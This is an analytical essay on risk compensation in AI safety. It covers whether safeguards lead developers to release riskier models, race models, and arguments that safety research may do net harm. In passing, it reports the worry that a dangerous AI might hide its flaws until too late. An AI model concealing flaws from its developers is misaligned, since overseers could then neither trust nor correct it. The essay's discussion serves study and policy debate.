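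This is evidence that people inside the companies are worried, and it makes restraint more plausible than it was in 2024. It does not show how much the companies were giving up because of danger. A company may also delay a release to finish testing or because the model is expensive to run. The statements from OpenAI and Anthropic were only about what might happen. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back.

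A company could also release nothing new and still become more capable, and more dangerous, every month. Staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. So a safety advance might change when the public gets a model without changing how quickly the company builds the next one.

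### Traces of offsetting in AI

If companies are withholding models because they are dangerous, better safeguards could lead them to release those models. Trammell suggests that something similar may already have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. The method makes models more reliable, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Trammell gives no evidence about any particular release.

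Even a company that cites a new safeguard as its reason for a release may not be offsetting the safety gain. Suppose that a public model carries a 1% risk of disaster and a stronger, unreleased model would carry 10% if released. A new safeguard halves both risks, and the company releases the stronger model. If it would otherwise have held that model back, the risk has risen from 1% to 5%. If it would have released the model anyway, the safeguard has cut the risk from 10% to 5%. The release looks the same in both cases, so identifying offsetting requires evidence about what the company would have done without the safeguard.

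The same problem affects Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8. The company fixed many of the model's alignment failures before release, but this doesn't show whether it would have delayed the release if they had remained unfixed. Internal records of release decisions could be better evidence, especially if a release was recorded as delayed because of a particular danger and then approved because of a particular safeguard.

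If a developer weakens its safety policy when a rival moves ahead, that would be evidence that competition makes developers take more risk, as the players in the experiment did after a rival's unsafe choice. It would count as offsetting only if the developer had weakened the policy because the technology had become safer.

In 2024, Trammell knew of no attempt to measure offsetting in AI or other areas with a risk of human extinction, and asked readers for examples, but none of those who replied gave one. The methods that worked for driving would be hard to apply to AI, because they rely on thousands of accidents, and a disaster of the kind in race models might happen only once. Researchers would instead have to study what developers do, such as how soon they release a model after a safety advance and how capable that model is. They would also have to wait long enough for developers to respond.

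## Does the argument prove too much against AI safety work?

The argument does not prove too much, because it does not apply to every safety gain. Greater risk-taking can outweigh a gain only where danger is making people much more cautious, which was not true of brakes or aircraft inspection. The argument also gives no good reason to make AI more dangerous. Several arguments that AI safety research does net harm involve other mechanisms, so they need separate answers.

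### Brakes, vaccines and aircraft inspection

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. When they summarised the work online in 2024, one reader worried that the work would make developers overconfident and lead them to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, replied that this reasoning proved too much because it implied that "most safety work in most previous fields was net negative". Shah added that the people who introduced seat belts probably spent little time thinking about offsetting, and that risk fell anyway.

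This objection works against the claim that people always offset safety gains in full, because better brakes, vaccines and aircraft inspections would then have saved nobody. But *Notes on risk compensation* derives full offsetting from assumptions that do not hold everywhere. One is that users can always gain a lot more by taking more risk, which fails for aircraft because airlines and their passengers would gain little from reckless flying.

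A limit on what people can gain from risk also limits how much of a safety advance they can cancel. Suppose a vaccine makes each contact 95% less likely to infect people, and people with no fear of the illness would have at most three times as many contacts as they do now. Even if they abandoned all caution, infections would fall to 15% of the old level or less. They might fully offset a smaller advance, but offsetting this one would take 20 times as many contacts. Drivers have more to gain from recklessness than airlines do, yet the better studies find that drivers cancel only part of the benefit of safety improvements.

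The reader agreed that safety work in other fields had mostly reduced risk, but thought AI was too different for the comparison to be informative. Developers can build AI without understanding it, and one failure may be unrecoverable, so they may not get the chance to correct their estimates of the danger. A single overconfident developer might also be enough to cause a disaster. The reader therefore expected safety research to reduce the perceived risk much more than the actual risk. Shah replied that these differences did not show that developers would take much more risk in response to safety work. Shah thought that if all work on building safe AI stopped, AI capabilities would advance at about the same speed. That reply was more convincing in 2024, when developers showed little restraint, than it is in late 2026.

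Shah and the reader also disagreed about what counts as offsetting. The reader included cases where a weak safety measure makes people less willing to adopt a stronger one. Shah called this an opportunity cost, and it is closer to crowding out than to offsetting. It matters only if the stronger measure was achievable. Shah put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%.

### Would more dangerous AI help?

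In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lower hazard can cause developers to switch from pacing to racing. A higher hazard should then cause racing developers to switch to pacing, so it seems that anyone who wants a safe pace should make AI more dangerous. This objection is correct about the model.

However, in the model, making AI more dangerous would not necessarily reduce the risk of disaster. In the earlier example, raising the hazard from 0.4 to 0.9 makes pacing an equilibrium, but racing remains one too. If the developers keep racing, the chance of disaster in the first unit of time rises from 33% to 59%. The change reduces the risk over that period only if it has more than a 44% chance of making them switch to pacing. A hazard above 1 would rule out racing for developers at the threshold, but developers already far above it would keep racing, at greater risk than before.

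Greater danger harms everyone who doesn't respond to it by taking more care. A dagger on the steering wheel would make most drivers careful, but it would also kill careful drivers when somebody else hit them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, so their average risk was higher.

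Even where danger does restrain a developer, a little more danger can lower the chance of survival. In Trammell's model of a lone developer, with k = 1 and a ceiling of 3 on capability, the chance of survival is 69% at S = 8. Undoing half the safety work lowers it to 47%, because the developer still builds the most capable system it can. The chance does not rise back above 69% until S falls below 1.6, when more than four fifths of the safety work is gone. Someone who started undoing safety work and stopped halfway would leave everyone in more danger, and could not reverse a disaster that happened in the meantime.

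There are also safer ways to restrain developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers hold back because a disaster would end their profits, but a regulator could do that too. Suppose the hazard stays at 0.4, and a regulator permanently closes both developers at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time whenever either is above the threshold. Racing is then worth 0.34 to each developer, the same as if the hazard were 0.9 and there were no regulator. If they race anyway, and closing them removes the danger, the chance of disaster in the first unit of time is 26%, compared with 33% without the regulator. At a closure rate above 0.6, pacing is the only equilibrium. A government can also repeal such a rule if it turns out badly.

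### Postponing a failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a broader argument against safety work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher before falling. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a higher fall does more harm. Their argument about AI has three main premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen.
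- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.

If all three are true, safety measures make the expected outcome worse. This holds even if no developer offsets safety gains by taking more risk, because AI keeps getting more powerful while safety measures postpone the failure. Cappelen and colleagues exempt aircraft checklists from the argument because checklists do not obviously make later crashes worse. Even if they led to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, the benefits of air travel would outweigh the harm.

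The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. If the risk is 10% every year, failure is certain eventually. But if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is only 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough. They argue that safety mechanisms depend on fallible people, and that each step toward perfection is harder than the last, whereas doing damage takes no precision. These are reasons for pessimism, but they do not make failure certain. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle because its conclusion is highly implausible.

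Total harm also matters, not just the size of the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss an example in which a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger but reduces the total number of deaths. They reply that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Small AI failures could likewise serve as warnings, so this part of their case is strongest against safety work that prevents small failures without making large ones less likely.

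### Safety methods that only careful developers adopt

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum post, argues that without regulation, safety research slows careful developers and lets reckless ones win. It assumes that developers with more capable AI improve it faster, that higher safety standards slow a developer down, that reckless developers are more likely to cause a disaster, and that careful developers adopt more of the standards outside researchers propose.

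A small example shows when this could happen. A careful developer and a reckless one start with equal chances of winning, and only the winner can cause a disaster:

| | Careful developer's chance of winning | Risk if it wins | Risk if the reckless developer wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 50% | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Only the careful developer adopts it, and slows down | 30% | 2% | 40% | 28.6% |
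| Only the careful developer adopts it, at no loss of speed | 50% | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| Both adopt it | 50% | 2% | 20% | 11% |

The overall risk rises if the method reduces the careful developer's chance of winning to below about 46%. A small loss of speed could be enough, because the careful developer was already fairly safe and had little to gain from the method. This happens because the more dangerous developer wins more often. It is not offsetting, since neither developer takes more risks in response to a safety gain.

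According to the post, its weakest assumption may be that safety standards slow developers. Research that makes precautions less burdensome could remove the slowdown. The post also acknowledges that even the worst developers might adopt some safety research, that investors and business customers might prefer safer companies, and that reckless developers might lose time to their own failures. It says these effects are probably not large enough, partly because a dangerous AI might hide its flaws until it is too late. It recommends spending more on advocacy and policy so that every developer has to meet the same standards.

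### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai's argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) does rest on offsetting. Some safety problems are obvious to company leaders and policymakers, who are unlikely to allow deployment until researchers have solved them. Others are obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may deploy an AI without noticing them. Solving the obvious problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.

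Suppose that leaders will deploy an AI once the danger they can see falls to 5%. The hidden danger is 30% today and falls by 3 percentage points a year. Without extra work on the visible problems, they will deploy in six years, when the hidden danger will be 12% and the total risk about 16%. If extra work lets them deploy in three years, the hidden danger will still be 21%, and the total risk will be 25%. But if they would have deployed in three years anyway, with a visible danger of 15%, the same work cuts the total risk from 33% to 25%.

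Several readers doubted that visible problems stop deployment. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. Another distrusted any argument against straightforward improvements that relied on how people might respond to them. Wei Dai replied that advances in AI capabilities could be defended in the same way, since they too do harm only if someone deploys a system too early or fails to secure it.

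A different reply is that researchers may have to solve visible problems before they can solve hidden ones. Wei Dai attributes a version of this argument to Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback. In this version, work on aligning current models builds knowledge researchers need for stronger ones. Wei Dai's own advice is to make hidden problems visible, which could be almost as useful as solving them if leaders do wait.

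### Reassuring outsiders and making AI more useful

*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a 2024 post about safety work inside the leading AI companies, and the discussion that followed it add the concern that this work makes the companies look safer while doing little for actual safety. The argument is that safety methods cannot keep up as companies build larger and more complex systems, but the research reassures customers, investors and regulators, who then allow the companies to continue. In this form of offsetting, the safety gain is mostly imaginary, and outsiders rather than developers drop their restraint.

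One critic doubted that outsiders notice how good a company's safety team is. If they don't, worse research would not alarm them much more. The critic also expected a good team to warn outsiders about dangerous capabilities and to make colleagues take signs of trouble more seriously. Axios's November 2026 report on worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI supports part of this reply, since the employees made their companies look less safe. Finally, the critic thought that imperfect methods might work long enough to get useful safety research out of AI systems.

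*Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025) considers the related argument that insiders can raise the alarm. It still objects to work at the leading companies, because they devote most of their resources to building superintelligence rather than aligning it, and nobody knows at what point the systems become catastrophically dangerous.

Safety research can also speed up AI development by making AI more useful. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Nobody could sell it profitably, so research that fixed the fault would create a market for it. According to *Safety isn’t safety without a social model*, technical safety advances sometimes make humanity less safe, but treating faster AI and greater safety as opposites is a mistake.

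The robot example involves offsetting if fear of accidents was keeping the product off the market. If researchers instead discover a safety technique that also makes AI more capable, progress can speed up without anyone taking more risk in response to the safety gain. *When is AI safety research harmful* treats cases where safety is all or nothing and very hard to achieve as the most worrying, because partial progress could then encourage deployment without preventing a disaster. It still favours continuing the research while its value is uncertain, since stopping a research programme is easier than starting one.

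### Delays and better information

Trammell thinks developers usually offset only part of a safety gain, and one reason is that they take time to respond. How much this delay helps depends on when the danger comes. In Gan's 18-month race, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. If developers need a year to offset a new safety method, a method that arrives at the start will be offset before those last months, while one that arrives in the ninth month will still be fully effective at the end.

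Much safety research also helps developers estimate how large the risk is, which can make them more restrained. A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* argued that this could make the research valuable even if developers would more than offset an ordinary safety gain. When developers disagree about the danger, the least worried is the most likely to press ahead, and shared evidence can bring their estimates closer together.

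In Trammell's model with k = 1, suppose the true level of safety work is 2, and five developers estimate it at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic developer chooses C = 2, which gives a 37% chance of survival if it deploys. If better evidence brought the highest estimate down to 2.2, that developer would choose C = 1.2, and the chance of survival would be 55%. Trammell welcomed the point and said concern about offsetting could be a reason to keep safety research informative in this way.

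Evidence of danger can still lead to false confidence later. The reader who worried about debate approved of experiments that deliberately produce misaligned models to study them, but feared that developers would fix only the problems they had seen and leave the underlying cause. If accurate evidence shows that a system is safer than developers feared, they may reasonably deploy more, even though outsiders bear part of the remaining risk.

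### Survival or total welfare?

Trammell's advice on choosing safety work assumes that the only goal is to maximise the probability of survival. The early safety improvements that made mass air travel possible did harm by that standard, because more people died in crashes, but they probably raised total welfare a great deal.

Someone who cares only about survival should sometimes accept more risk from AI, because AI can help with other threats to humanity, as one reader of *Notes on risk compensation* noted. Suppose those threats carry a 20% risk of extinction, and an AI that itself carries a 10% risk would halve that figure. Deploying the AI raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. A safety advance that persuaded a developer to deploy it would therefore increase the risk from AI but slightly reduce the overall risk of extinction. Counting AI's other benefits would strengthen the case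 for deployment, although the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk.

### Choosing safety work that developers will offset less

Other things being equal, Trammell would choose areas where developers need a long time to turn a safety gain into more capability. But a long delay makes it hard to tell whether the work has done any lasting good. Developers may also be slow to respond because the dangerous systems are still many years away, in which case methods designed now may not work on them.

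Trammell would also look for methods that make systems much safer if developers would deploy them anyway, but do little for more capable systems that developers are holding back out of fear. This fits Wei Dai's argument, since solving a problem cannot bring deployment forward if the problem was not delaying it. But many people may already be working on systems close to release, so an extra researcher there is more likely to crowd out someone else's work. The most capable systems may also be the most dangerous, and making them safe could take years of preparation.

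If a method reduces the extra risk that comes with greater capability, developers offset more of the safety gain the better they consider life without AI to be. Trammell suggests that this might favour safety work on Chinese systems over American ones, because the United States is richer, but adds that the advice reverses if Chinese decision-makers have better lives. It also reverses for methods that mainly help less capable systems. This criterion is hard to use because a published method can spread to both countries.

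Developers take less extra risk when they underestimate how well a safety method works. The extreme version would be to improve safety in secret, but Trammell points out that a developer usually has to know about a method to use it. Playing down the benefits would also make it harder to persuade reckless developers to adopt the method, which is worth doing if the argument about uneven adoption is right. Correcting exaggerated claims about a method that does not work has no such drawback.

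Finally, Trammell suggests combining safety work with a cap on capability, or telling decision-makers about dangers they have underestimated, for example by testing models. A cap stops developers from turning a safety gain into more capability, but it gives up any benefits of a more capable system and may not constrain every competitor.
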